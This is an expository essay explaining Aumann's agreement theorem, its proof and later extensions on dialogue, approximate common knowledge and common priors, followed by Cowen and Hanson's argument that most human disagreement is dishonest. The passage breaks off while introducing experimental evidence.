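# Agreeing to disagree: Aumann's theorem and Cowen and Hanson's argument about honest disagreement

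## Aumann's theorem: what it says and why it is true

Aumann's agreement theorem is a result in probability theory about two people with opinions on the same question. If they started from the same probabilities, and their current opinions are common knowledge, then those opinions are identical. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's opinion, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved the theorem in 1976. Economists use it to study markets and games, and two of them, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, used it to argue that most human disagreement is dishonest.

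Informed people who respect each other often disagree. Two doctors may give the same patient different odds of recovery and go on disagreeing even though each knows the other's estimate. Aumann's theorem seems to rule this out. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall that when they came across the result as students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it. Aumann (1976), in the four-page paper *Agreeing to Disagree*, admitted to "some diffidence" about publishing a result that is mathematically trivial once the framework is in place. Both reactions are reasonable, because the proof takes only a few lines and nearly all of the surprise comes from the definitions.

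### Priors, partitions and common knowledge

A person's *prior* is the set of probabilities they assign before receiving any private information. A *posterior* is the probability they assign after updating the prior on what they have learned. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a small example in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015). Somebody is an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman, and two observers give each possibility a prior of 1/4. The first observer then learns the person's sex, and the second learns the person's age. If the person is an old woman, the first observer's posterior for "woman" is 1, while the second's is still 1/2.

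Aumann uses an *information partition* to represent what each observer has learned. It divides the possible states of the world into cells, and the observer knows which cell contains the actual state but not which state in that cell is actual. The first observer's cells are "women" and "men", and the second's are "old" and "young". An observer's posterior for an event is the share of their cell's prior probability that belongs to states where the event is true.

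*Common knowledge* is something both people know, both know that both know, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates it with a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows, until a student mentions it out loud. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but now everyone knows that everyone knows, and everyone knows that too. Before Aumann's 1976 paper, Friedell had analysed the idea mathematically, and the philosopher David Lewis had put it at the centre of his theory of convention. Aumann contributed a definition in terms of partitions that makes common knowledge easy to compute.

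To find what is common knowledge, we start with the true state and add every state that person 1 cannot rule out. For each of those, we add every state that person 2 could not rule out if it were the true one. We then do the same for person 1, and keep alternating until the set stops growing. The final set contains every state that one person might think the other might think the first might think possible, to any depth. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in all of these states.

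Sets of this kind divide up the states, and mathematicians call that division the *finest common coarsening* of the two partitions, which is the most detailed division that never splits a cell of either person's partition. In Aaronson's example it has one cell. The first observer can't tell "old woman" from "young woman", and the second can't tell "old woman" from "old man". The first also can't tell "old man" from "young man", so all four states belong to the same cell. The two observers' only common knowledge is therefore that the person is one of the four.

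### The theorem and its proof

Aumann proved that if two people share a prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal, no matter how different their evidence is.

Call the event A, the shared prior p, and the two posteriors q₁ and q₂.

1. Let P be the cell of the finest common coarsening that contains the true state. Common knowledge confines both people to P.
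2. P consists of whole cells of person 1's partition, with no overlaps and nothing left over. Call them P¹, P², P³ and so on.
3. It is common knowledge that person 1's posterior is q₁, so it is q₁ in every one of these cells, including the ones person 1 knows to be false. For each cell Pʲ, then, p(A ∩ Pʲ) = q₁ × p(Pʲ).
4. Adding these equations up over all the cells gives p(A ∩ P) = q₁ × p(P). Person 1's posterior is q₁ on P as a whole.
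5. P also consists of whole cells of person 2's partition. The same reasoning gives p(A ∩ P) = q₂ × p(P), and so q₁ = q₂.

The same arithmetic applies to a school, with classes as person 1's cells and sports teams as person 2's. If every class is 60% girls, the school is 60% girls. Suppose the same pupils are also sorted into sports teams, and every team has the same share of girls. That share must also be 60%, because the teams together make up the same school.

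The common prior matters in step 5, where both sums have to use the same p. Whether real people share priors is a separate question, and Aumann did not consider everyday disagreements conclusive evidence that they don't. The proof also shows that both posteriors equal the probability of A given P, which is the probability an outsider would assign if they knew only what is common knowledge. So when two people agree in Aumann's sense, their private evidence makes no difference to the probability either of them gives.

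### Knowing each other's opinion is not enough

The theorem seems paradoxical mostly because people read "common knowledge" as "they know each other's opinions". Aumann rules out that reading with an example that has four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. Person 1 can tell {a, b} from {c, d}, and Person 2 can tell {a, b, c} from {d}. The event A is {a, d}, and the true state is a.

| If the state is | Is A true? | Person 1 thinks it is | Person 1's posterior | Person 2 thinks it is | Person 2's posterior |
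|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | a or b | 1/2 | a, b or c | 1/3 |
| b | no | a or b | 1/2 | a, b or c | 1/3 |
| c | no | c or d | 1/2 | a, b or c | 1/3 |
| d | yes | c or d | 1/2 | d | 1 |

In state a, person 1's posterior is 1/2 and person 2's is 1/3. Person 1 knows that the state is a or b, and person 2 would have a posterior of 1/3 in either, so person 1 knows person 2's posterior. Person 2 also knows person 1's posterior, because it is 1/2 in every state. Two rational people with the same prior can therefore know each other's posteriors and still disagree.

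Person 2's posterior is not common knowledge, because person 2 cannot be sure that person 1 knows it. Person 2 cannot rule out c, and if c were the true state, person 1 would know only that the state was c or d, and would not know whether person 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1. In the proof, P is all four states. Person 1's posterior is the same in all of them but person 2's is not, so step 3 holds for person 1 and fails for person 2.

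Adding a few more levels would not help in general. *The Quantum Agreement Theorem* (García Díaz, Brandenburger and Scarpa, 2026) points out that, for any finite number of levels, two people can be certain of each other's probabilities to that depth and still disagree.

### What happens when they talk

The two people in Aumann's example can reach agreement by taking turns stating their posteriors. Person 1 starts with 1/2. Person 2 learns nothing from this, since person 1 would have said 1/2 in any state, and replies with 1/3. Both know that this reply rules out d, because in state d person 2 would have said 1. Person 1 already knew the state was not d and repeats 1/2. But in state c, person 1 would now have known the state was c and would have said 0. Person 2 therefore rules out c, which leaves a and b, and moves to 1/2. The exchange ends with both at 1/2, after the announcements 1/2, 1/3,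 1/2 and 1/2.

Neither person gave any reasons. Person 1 never changed their number, and person 2 came to agree because person 1 repeated it after an announcement that might have changed it.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that if two people share a prior and their partitions have finitely many cells, stating their posteriors back and forth brings them to a common posterior. Aaronson explains this with a counting argument. An announcement that its hearer could not have predicted splits at least one cell of the hearer's partition. Split cells never rejoin, because these idealised reasoners forget nothing, and with finitely many states the splitting has to stop. Once it stops, every further announcement is predictable from what is already common knowledge. The posteriors are therefore common knowledge themselves, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

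The number of steps is finite but can still be large. For any number n, the 1982 paper has an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. In a case that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis worked out in 2023, one person says 3/4 and the other says 1/4, then both repeat their numbers, and then both say 3/4. Almost every repetition eliminates states in which the speaker would by then have been certain one way or the other, much as person 1's second "1/2" eliminated c. A bystander, though, would see two stubborn people, one of whom suddenly gives in.

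Their 2023 theorem goes further and covers any finite list of alternating opinions, however erratic, in which nobody who says 0 or 1 is contradicted by the next speaker. For every such list, some prior and some pair of partitions would make it the opening of a perfectly rational conversation. So without knowing something about the speakers' evidence, we can almost never show from their stated probabilities that they are irrational.

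### Why nobody can announce the direction of disagreement

At every step of a rational conversation with a common prior, the speaker can expect to be contradicted, but cannot expect the reply to be higher or lower on average than what they have just said. In the example above, when person 2 has just said 1/3, person 2 thinks the state is a, b or c, each with chance 1/3. Person 1 will say 1/2 next if the state is a or b, and 0 if it is c. So person 2 expects to hear 1/2 with chance 2/3 and 0 with chance 1/3, which averages to 1/3, the number person 2 has just said.

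Hanson (2002) proved the general form in *Disagreement is unpredictable*. If two people share a prior, person 1 cannot reliably tell person 2 whether person 2's future estimate will be higher or lower than person 1's present one. The proof again averages over the cell P. Over P, the averages of person 1's estimate and of person 1's forecast of person 2's estimate both equal the average of the quantity being estimated. The difference between them therefore averages zero. If it were common knowledge that the difference is never negative, it would have to be zero in every state.

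The word "tell" matters here, because a person can privately predict the direction of a disagreement. Before anyone speaks in Aumann's example, person 1 holds 1/2 and knows that person 2 holds 1/3. But if person 1 said "you will be lower than me", the forecast would become false. Had person 1 seen {c, d}, they would have expected person 2 to hold 2/3 on average, so person 2 could infer from the remark that the state is a or b. Person 2 would then move to 1/2, the same probability as person 1.

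Aaronson sums this up by saying that rational disagreements should follow "unbiased random walks" until they end in agreement. This is true for an eavesdropper who has heard only the announcements and should expect the next one to equal the last one on average. The claim is too strong if it means that neither speaker can use private information to predict what comes next.

Hanson's result also needs weaker assumptions about the conversation than the convergence theorem does. It applies during a discussion, not only at its end, and it holds even when participants receive new private evidence between statements, which can keep the discussion from ever settling.

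### Agreeing is not the same as pooling evidence

People who have agreed in this way have often, in effect, shared everything they know. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where both people start out treating every bias as equally likely. Someone who has then seen h heads in n tosses gives the next toss a chance of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. Suppose each person privately sees one toss, heads for person 1 and tails for person 2. Their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/3. If each knows that the other saw a single toss, each can infer the result of that toss from the other's posterior, and both move to 1/2.

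But a posterior of 2/3 could also come from four tosses with three heads, and 1/3 from four tosses with one. When neither person knows how many tosses the other had, each has some reason to rely on their own tosses, and Aumann remarks that exchanging posteriors once need not lead them to agree.

Suppose each person independently had an even chance of getting one toss or four, and both in fact got four, with three heads for person 1 and one head for person 2. When person 1 hears the estimate of 1/3, they think it more likely came from a single toss that landed tails, so they lower their own estimate only to 16/29, about 0.55. Person 2 raises theirs to 13/29, about 0.45. They still disagree, but only a person with four tosses would give these new estimates, so after the second exchange both reach 1/2, the same estimate they would have reached by sharing the results of all eight tosses.

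Sometimes the process stops short of that. Suppose two people each look at a different one of two fair coins and estimate the probability that the coins match. Whatever each sees, both say 1/2. Each could have predicted the other's answer, so neither learns anything from it, however often they repeat it. If they told each other what they saw, they would know whether the coins match. *Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011) gives an example with the same structure, in which two firms each know only whether they themselves are profitable and want to know whether both are in the same situation.

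This can happen because, as the proof shows, the agreed number is the probability of the event given only what is common knowledge. Pooling would give the probability based on all the information the two people have between them, which can include far more than what is common knowledge. The theorem guarantees that they end up with the same opinion, but not that it is the best one their evidence could support.

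Exchanging estimates can also move both people beyond where either started, rather than to a point in between. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes two people who want to know whether a coin is biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, and who start out thinking the two equally likely. The coin is flipped twice, and each person sees one flip, picked at random, without knowing which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both put the chance of a heads bias at 90%. When the first says so, the second goes up to about 94%, because the first may have seen a different flip. On hearing the new estimate, the first moves to 94% too. If they had told each other which flip they had seen, they would have reached 90% if it was the same one and about 99% if it was not.

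Cases like the matching coins are rare. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in their 1982 paper that if the probabilities are picked at random, then with probability 1 a single step of exchange takes the two people to the pooled answer. The matching coins example depends on the coins being exactly fair. If the second coin instead lands heads 52% of the time, the first person will say 0.52 after seeing heads and 0.48 after seeing tails. The second person can then work out how the first coin landed and announce whether the two match. This works only because the first person is exact to the second decimal place and the second knows how to decode the number. If both rounded to "about even", they would learn no more than they did with fair coins.

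## Which assumptions the theorem needs

To infer from an announcement of 0.52 that the first coin landed heads, the listener has to know how the speaker forms estimates, trust the speaker's arithmetic and start from the same prior. Aumann's proof assumes all of this, along with common knowledge of the opinions, which people may never quite achieve. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed slightly and the two opinions will still end up close, but the conclusion does not follow without some form of common prior.

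### Nearly common knowledge

Certainty to any finite number of levels leaves room for disagreement. In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet tried keeping all the levels and relaxing the certainty instead. A person *p-believes* something if they give it a probability of at least p. Something is *common p-belief* if both people p-believe it, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on without end. Zvika Neeman later sharpened their result, and Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, give the sharpened version. If two people share a prior, and their posteriors q₁ and q₂ for some event are common p-belief between them, then

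|q₁ − q₂| ≤ 1 − p.

At p = 0.95 the gap is at most 0.05, so if one person says 60%, the other must be between 55% and 65%. Setting p = 1 gives Aumann's theorem.

The proof is a looser version of Aumann's. Let C be the set of states in which the two posteriors are common p-belief, and let x be the prior probability of the event given C. The states in which person 1 p-believes C include all of C and form whole cells of person 1's partition. Person 1's posterior is q₁ in each of those cells, so the event's probability given all these states together is also q₁. C makes up at least a share p of their total probability. So q₁ can be as low as px, if the event never happens in the rest of these states, or as high as px + (1 − p), if it always does. The same limits apply to q₂, so the two posteriors can differ by at most 1 − p. With p = 0.95 and x = 0.6, both lie between 0.57 and 0.62.

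Aumann's four-state example, where the posteriors in state a are 1/2 and 1/3, fits this pattern. Person 2 assigns probability 2/3 to the state being a or b, and in those two states person 1 knows both posteriors. The largest p for which the posteriors are common p-belief is 2/3, so the formula gives a maximum gap of 1/3, and the actual gap is 1/6.

So the theorem still approximately holds when there is a little doubt at every level. That matters because exact common knowledge may be very rare. Harvey Lederman's doctoral thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, discusses two generals who must attack together but can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp. On the usual analysis they never attack, since whoever sent the last message can't be sure it arrived. Lederman finds it absurd that even seventeen messages wouldn't be enough, and concludes that people coordinate without common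 knowledge. If he is right, only an approximate theorem could apply to them.

Recent work has extended the approximate theorem. Pacuit and Yang replace probabilities with *plausibility measures*, which rank events without necessarily giving them numbers, and look for the minimal conditions a model of belief must meet for a version of the result to hold. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, extend approximate agreement from countable sets of states to any probability space, including those with continuous quantities. Their results also cover conversations over a noisy channel, where neither person hears exactly what the other said.

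### A shared model of each other

Aumann's proof also assumes that the two information partitions are common knowledge. Aumann pointed this out and said that it does not make the theorem less general. He argued that a full description of a state of the world includes how information reaches each person, so anyone who understands what the states are knows what each person would know in each of them.

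In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson also counts both people's mental states as part of the state of the world, but he notes a difficulty he doesn't resolve. If each brain stores n bits, a person would seem to need more than n bits to reason about every possible state of both brains.

Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, argues that the proof requires more common knowledge than is usually stated. The two people must commonly know which prior they share, that each updates by conditioning on evidence, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that they update only on truths. For each of these assumptions, Lederman shows that a natural weakening allows two people with the same prior to disagree even though their posteriors are common knowledge.

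In one of his examples, two people called Evens and Odds each estimate the probability that a number from 1 to 6 is even. Evens learns which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 contains the number, so her posterior is always 1/2. Odds learns whether it is in 1–3 or 4–6. If it is in 1–3, both started with a prior that made all six numbers equally likely, and Odds says 1/3. If it is in 4–6, Odds started with a different prior, which made 5 four times as likely as any other number. 4 and 6 together then have a third of the probability within 4–6, so Odds again says 1/3.

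Suppose the number is 1. Odds and Evens have the same prior, but one has a posterior of 1/2 and the other 1/3. These posteriors are common knowledge because they never vary. Odds knows that they share a prior, but he doesn't know that Evens knows it. For all Odds knows, the number is 3, and then Evens could not rule out 4, where their priors differ. The last step of Aumann's proof fails here because it requires each person to have the same prior in every state that common knowledge leaves open.

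In a second example, the two people have common knowledge that they share a prior, but not of which prior it is, and they disagree, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2. A defender of the theorem could answer that if only one prior is rational, fully rational people will know which one. Lederman suggests two replies. The right prior might depend on physical chances that nobody can know without evidence. A rational person may also be unsure of things that reasoning alone could settle, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. The second reply seems hard to answer, since nobody fully knows their own prior, let alone someone else's.

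Modeling knowledge with partitions assumes that when people don't know something, they know that they don't. Samet showed in 1990 that the theorem holds without this assumption. As the Alignment Forum post *contra common knowledge* points out, that result still requires that people know only truths and know that they know them. It therefore doesn't cover someone who mistakes a forged letter for a real one.

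Confidence in the other person's reasoning also matters. Aumann wrote that people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of mistakes in calculating their posteriors. He meant the systematic biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented, not slips of arithmetic. If I think your estimate may be biased, it tells me less about your evidence, so I have a reason not to move all the way to your estimate.

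Wei Dai's 2009 LessWrong post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* turns the point about partitions into a practical objection. To infer someone's evidence from their probability, you have to know their partition exactly. They also have to know that you know it, or they can't work out what you will infer from their next announcement. Dai writes that with one error "the whole thing falls apart". The two people could much more easily tell each other their evidence, and then nobody would need Aumann's theorem to explain why they agree. Dai also concludes that until the exchange is complete, two honest truth-seekers with a common prior can rationally disagree, and that they may go on disagreeing because finishing would take too long.

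A commenter replied that people who can't finish the calculation should say they are unsure what to think, but that they are usually certain that they disagree and that the other person knows it too. Dai found this intuitively appealing, and suggested that people might not admit uncertainty because nobody had told them they should. The commenter's point has some force, because a hard calculation is a reason to doubt one's own answer as much as the other person's.

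### Unlimited talk and computation

We can calculate how long the exchange would take. Aaronson set out to show that it would often be impractically long, which would have explained why honest people disagree, but he proved nearly the opposite.

His result has two parameters. The tolerance ε is how far apart the final estimates may be, and δ is the probability of failing to get that close. Suppose two people share a prior and take turns stating their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. Aaronson proved that they will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

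1/(δε²) messages.

If two people want to be within 0.1 of each other with probability at least 90%, both ε and δ are 0.1, and the limit is 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 would raise the limit to 4,000. In an interview with The Philosophical Muser, Aaronson said the number would probably be much smaller in practice.

This limit is on the number of messages, not their length, and an exact estimate might have a great many digits. Aaronson therefore also considered two-bit messages, in which each person says only whether their estimate is well above, well below or close to what an eavesdropper would estimate. The limit he proved for these is 3,072 times as large, or about three million messages in the same example, but he did not try to reduce it.

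However much two people know, they can exchange at most 1/(δε²) messages while their estimates are more than ε apart with probability at least δ. Each new estimate is the previous speaker's estimate plus a correction. The correction averages zero, because nobody can announce in advance which way the next estimate will differ, so each message raises the average squared estimate by the average squared correction. While the two are that far apart, each rise is more than δε². The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their average square can't exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rises.

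The guarantee is an average over the shared prior, so even if both people expect to agree, they may need far longer than expected in an unlucky state of the world. If the actual state is one that both thought extremely unlikely, there is no guarantee. Exact agreement can also require them to exchange everything they know.

It also assumes that people can do the necessary calculations. If each person has n bits of information, there can be as many as 2²ⁿ states to consider, so Aaronson designed a second procedure for people with limited computing power. They can calculate the quantity in any given state and draw random samples from the states that either of them might have considered possible before the conversation. Each person samples some states, then samples what the other would think possible in each of those, and continues for as many levels as there will be messages. They also add a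 little random noise to their messages, so that a small error in an estimate can't produce a completely different message. An onlooker with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish their conversation from one between two perfect reasoners.

The number of steps this procedure takes does not depend on n either, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even at ε = δ = 1/2, where "agreement" means being within 50 percentage points half the time, it takes more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ steps, a number with over 11,000 digits. Aaronson expects that better procedures exist. He also points out that the procedure takes so many steps partly because his reasoners cannot directly sample states that fit what has already been said, which real people can presumably do to some extent. Dai was not persuaded, and wrote that even a procedure computer scientists would call practical is likely to be beyond people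 who can't multiply three-digit numbers in their heads.

Aaronson (2004) concluded in *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, a talk on the same work, that when two people disagree, there must be some reason besides a lack of time to communicate. He has shown this for people who share a prior and can calculate without limit. When their ability to calculate is limited, he has shown only that the difficulty of reaching agreement need not grow with the amount they know.

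Hanson studied limited reasoners he called *Bayesian wannabes*, who lack the computing power to be perfect Bayesians but can still make sense of what their estimates would be if they had it. As Aaronson summarises the result, if two wannabes agree to disagree about some fact, then under certain assumptions they must also disagree about something that doesn't depend on the state of the world, such as a mathematical question or how large one person's errors are on average. Private information about the world can't justify this second disagreement, so differences in information can't fully explain the first. Hanson's result doesn't give the two a way to settle their disagreement. It also assumes that both people's estimates pass certain consistency checks, and a commenter on Dai's post objected that real people's estimates generally don't.

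Some computer scientists have since adapted agreement protocols to conversations between a person and an AI model. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Natalie Collina and co-authors have the model make a prediction and the person respond with an estimate, and the two continue until their estimates are close. Neither needs a prior, but both must be *calibrated* in a suitable sense, which roughly means that things they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This is enough to recover a version of Aaronson's bound. Aran Nayebi treats AI alignment as a problem of reaching approximate agreement, and proves that the amount of communication has to grow with the number of objectives the parties must agree on. Both approaches keep the conversation but replace perfect rationality with something easier to check.

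### The common prior

Suppose two people with no evidence initially assign probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 to the same event. Telling each other their probabilities won't change them, because each already knows that the other's probability carries no information. Applying Aumann's theorem to rational people therefore requires some reason to think that their priors match.

The economist John Harsanyi defended the assumption of common priors in 1968. He argued that differences in people's probabilities should come only from differences in their information, so people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different opinions. Aumann called this view the Harsanyi doctrine and thought it was implicit in much of the work on how experts can reconcile their estimates. Reconciling them makes sense if it is a roundabout way of exchanging information, but not if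 the differences are innate.

Aumann also saw that his theorem could count against the common prior assumption. People who respect each other do "disagree heartily" about probabilities. If a common prior rules that out, perhaps they don't have one, or perhaps they suspect each other of bias. Stephen Morris made the argument more forcefully in 1995. He wrote that people with a common prior could never publicly disagree about anything, and that because apparently rational people do so all the time, the assumption will fail to explain important features of the world. Lederman replies that this blames the wrong assumption, because people with a common prior can publicly disagree if they don't commonly know which prior it is.

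Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that the meaning of the common prior assumption is unclear, because in most real situations there was never a time before anyone had private information. People have only their present beliefs about the world and about each other's beliefs, and the prior is a mathematical device for summarising them. Aumann defended the assumption in a reply in the same journal issue. Two years later, Yossi Feinberg showed how to state it without referring to an earlier stage. Under certain conditions, people's present beliefs could have come from a common prior if and only if an outsider could not make a sure profit by betting against them all.

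This gives the assumption a meaning, but it does not show that rational people must satisfy it, because the usual rules of Bayesian rationality apply to each person separately. Suppose again that one person gives an event a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.7. An outsider can pay the first person 40 cents for a promise of a dollar if the event happens, then sell the same promise to the second for 60 cents. The outsider makes 20 cents whatever happens, but the other two each expect to gain by their own estimates, and neither has contradicted themselves.

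An agreement theorem can hold without a full common prior. In *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, Yang and Brandenburger (2026) prove one in which two people need only assign the same probabilities when they have the same information. They also show that a common prior may not be enough. In one example, both people start out certain that the state is d and turn out to be wrong. Their prior gave every other state a probability of zero, so it does not determine what they should believe next. One becomes certain that the state is b and the other that it is c, and this total disagreement is common to both. Yang and Brandenburger's theorem rules out such cases by requiring that whatever a person is certain of also counts as part of their information.

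Hanson tried to fill the remaining gap with an argument that differing priors are themselves usually irrational. His 2006 paper *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* starts from the fact that people have beliefs about where their priors came from. They may think that genes, upbringing or chance made them optimistic. Standard models can't represent such beliefs, because they treat everyone's prior as fixed and known. Hanson therefore adds a *pre-prior*, which gives probabilities to the ways in which priors could have been handed out as well as to ordinary events. He then requires that, for every way of handing them out,

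a person's prior for an event = their pre-prior for that event, given that priors were handed out in that way.

He calls a person who meets this condition *pre-rational*. In effect, they treat the fact that they ended up with their particular prior as evidence.

Hanson illustrates the condition with two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose the first gives an infinite universe a probability of 0.8, the second gives it 0.3, and both attribute the difference to their priors. Suppose the first astronomer also believes that they could just as easily have had each other's priors, whether or not the universe is infinite. Then who has which prior is no evidence about the universe's size, so her pre-prior for an infinite universe must be the same whether or not the priors were swapped. But the condition requires it to be 0.8 if they weren't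 swapped and 0.3 if they were, so she can't hold this belief and satisfy the condition.

To keep her prior, she has to believe that she would have received a different one only if the chances of an infinite universe had been different too. She must also believe that her colleague's prior has no such link to the truth, except through its connection with hers. Her colleague has to believe the reverse. People with different priors can therefore both be pre-rational only if they also disagree about where their priors came from, which is the claim in the paper's title. Hanson thinks this is hard to reconcile with what we know about heredity. If a brother and sister each had the same random chance of inheriting a gene for optimism, neither can think that their own inheritance was the one linked to the truth. Evolution may have shaped human priors to suit the world, but that does not favour one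 sibling's prior over the other's.

The argument makes it much harder to dismiss a disagreement as a difference in priors. But two people can also have different pre-priors, and the condition does not force these to agree. Gul's objection also applies more strongly here, since nobody held a pre-prior before they had a prior. Hanson can answer that people have opinions about heredity and upbringing today, and that these should fit with their other opinions.

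A more practical difficulty is deciding what to do after finding that one's beliefs break the condition. Suppose someone learns that a coin flip decided whether they would give some event a probability of 0.8 or 0.3. They cannot consistently believe this and keep 0.8. But the condition does not determine whether they should move to 0.55, halfway between the two, move to some other number, or revise their view of how the coin flip relates to the event.

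## Cowen and Hanson's case that most disagreements are dishonest

Whether ordinary disagreement is rational depends on how far rational people's priors can differ. Under the Harsanyi doctrine they can't differ at all, while some theorists hold that a prior, like a taste, can't be mistaken. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) set this issue aside and asked whether disagreements are honest. The answer depends only on which differences in priors the disputants themselves consider rational, and whether they apply that standard to themselves.

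Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest when its main cause is that the disputants "systematically violate the rationality standards that they profess and hold up for others". For example, a professor is dishonest in this sense if she calls a colleague biased for rating his own work above everyone else's but does the same with her own work, even if she believes what she says.

### The argument

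Cowen and Hanson present their conclusion as tentative. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. Truth-seekers with a common prior do not knowingly disagree, even if we relax most of Aumann's other assumptions.
2. People do knowingly disagree, persistently and in predictable directions.
3. Neither lying nor ignorance of the theory explains this, so people's priors must differ.
4. The likeliest difference is that each person's prior says "I reason better than others".
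5. People criticise others for favouring themselves without evidence, so they uphold a standard that forbids such a prior.
6. Most disagreements therefore come mainly from people breaking a standard they uphold.

In their main example, John and Mary look out of different windows and see the same car speed away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary believes that John is honest and would agree with her given the same information, she has no good reason to favour her own impression just because it is hers. If she has better eyesight, John should favour her impression too.

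Suppose John says the car is six years old and Mary says three. In practice, Mary can usually predict that John's next estimate will be above three. If they shared a prior and reasoned well, she could not correctly announce this prediction, so at least one of them is misusing the other's estimate.

Cowen and Hanson argue that bias alone does not explain disagreement. They compare a person to a company with many irrational employees and a truth-seeking chief executive, who treats the employees' reports as data and corrects for their biases. Two such companies would not knowingly disagree in their official statements. Likewise, people with a similar "rational core" could have many biases and still come to agree with each other.

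Lying is a poor explanation because people have a strong impression that they believe what they say in arguments. They sometimes accuse opponents of insincerity but rarely admit to it themselves. If ignorance of the theory were the cause, teaching it should end most disagreement, but Cowen and Hanson saw that people who had learned the theory went on disagreeing, even with each other.

That leaves priors, which can't contain a separate inborn opinion on every topic because, as Cowen and Hanson note, people can form detailed opinions on far more topics than there are bits in human DNA. But genes could encode a general belief that one reasons better than others. Our opinions also vary randomly with our mood, how we first frame a question and what else is on our minds. A truth-seeker who knew this would want to average many people's impressions. Someone who believes they reason better than others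 will keep their own instead, so every topic can produce a new lasting dispute.

John might then have a prior belief that he reasons better than Mary, while Mary has the opposite belief. John can even accept that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary the better reasoner. These priors are consistent, but they violate what Cowen and Hanson call *indexical independence*. An indexical fact is one about who "I" am. If we already know John's and Mary's intelligence, education and experience, learning which of them is "me" should not help us predict which of them is right. Yet John might give "John reasons better" a probability of 70% if he is John and 30% if he is Mary. Hanson's argument about pre-priors raises a similar objection, because John must think that the accident of birth that gave him his prior favoured the truth.

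Cowen and Hanson use people's complaints about others as evidence that people reject such priors. We object when a school administrator picks his own son for an award, or when a manager gives herself the important sales presentation. We usually complain that such people sincerely believe something flattering without sufficient reason. Surveys suggest that such beliefs are widespread. In one, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field.

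People are often embarrassed when they contradict themselves but rarely when they break this standard. Cowen and Hanson think this is partly because self-confidence benefits people, as it does a salesman who believes in his product. Breaking the standard is also easier to deny. If someone points out that you have contradicted yourself, there isn't much you can say, but in a disagreement you can always blame the other person.

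### How rare meta-rational people are

Cowen and Hanson call someone *meta-rational* if they honestly seek the truth, form opinions as the theory of disagreement requires and have no self-favouring prior. Two such people would recognise each other in a long enough conversation, because their opinions would follow the random walk described earlier. After that, they would no longer disagree dishonestly.

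Suppose N people each have C long conversations with people picked at random. That makes CN/2 conversations, since each involves two people. If a fraction f of the people are meta-rational, both partners will be meta-rational in a fraction f² of the conversations. The expected number of agreeing pairs is therefore

f²CN/2.

If f, the fraction of people who are meta-rational, is one in ten thousand, and two billion people have 100 long conversations each, there should be 1,000 agreeing pairs. If two million academics have 1,000 each, there should be 10. Cowen and Hanson knew of none, except perhaps among cult members and fans, whose agreement has a more obvious explanation. They conclude that meta-rational people are extremely rare unless they have no way to recognise each other, so none of us has much reason to think we are meta-rational.

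The calculation assumes that people meet at random and that every conversation is long enough. If meta-rational people sought each other out, there would be more pairs. It also depends on somebody noticing the pairs, which is doubtful when a thousand pairs among two billion people is only one person in a million. Even these pairs could disagree honestly about values, so an observer might not pick them out. Of the 200 meta-rational academics, about nine in ten would never have had a long conversation with another.

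The formula is more useful for ruling out large fractions. If one academic in ten were meta-rational, each of them would have about 100 colleagues with whom they no longer disagreed dishonestly, and we would surely have noticed.

If you still hope to be meta-rational, Cowen and Hanson advise asking whether you are more likely than your opponent to be seeking the truth at that moment. They argue that being cleverer or better informed is not a good enough reason to disagree, because an opponent who was seeking the truth would already have allowed for it. They suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, strong emotion, an inability to explain one's reasons or an unwillingness to hear the other side. You might then disagree only with people who show these signs more strongly than you do.

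Cowen and Hanson acknowledge that self-deceivers can pick whichever signs make their opponents look worse. Taking a middle position doesn't solve this problem either, since people can disagree about where the middle is. They admit that they have "no general recipe" and hope only that readers will become a bit more wary of their own judgement.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Cowen and Hanson cite an unpublished 2004 manuscript by Hanson and William Nelson, *An Experimental Test of Agreeing to Disagree*, as experimental evidence that disagreement persists, but don't describe its design or results. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) ran a test in which everyone knew the correct prior, so different priors about the facts could not explain the disagreement.

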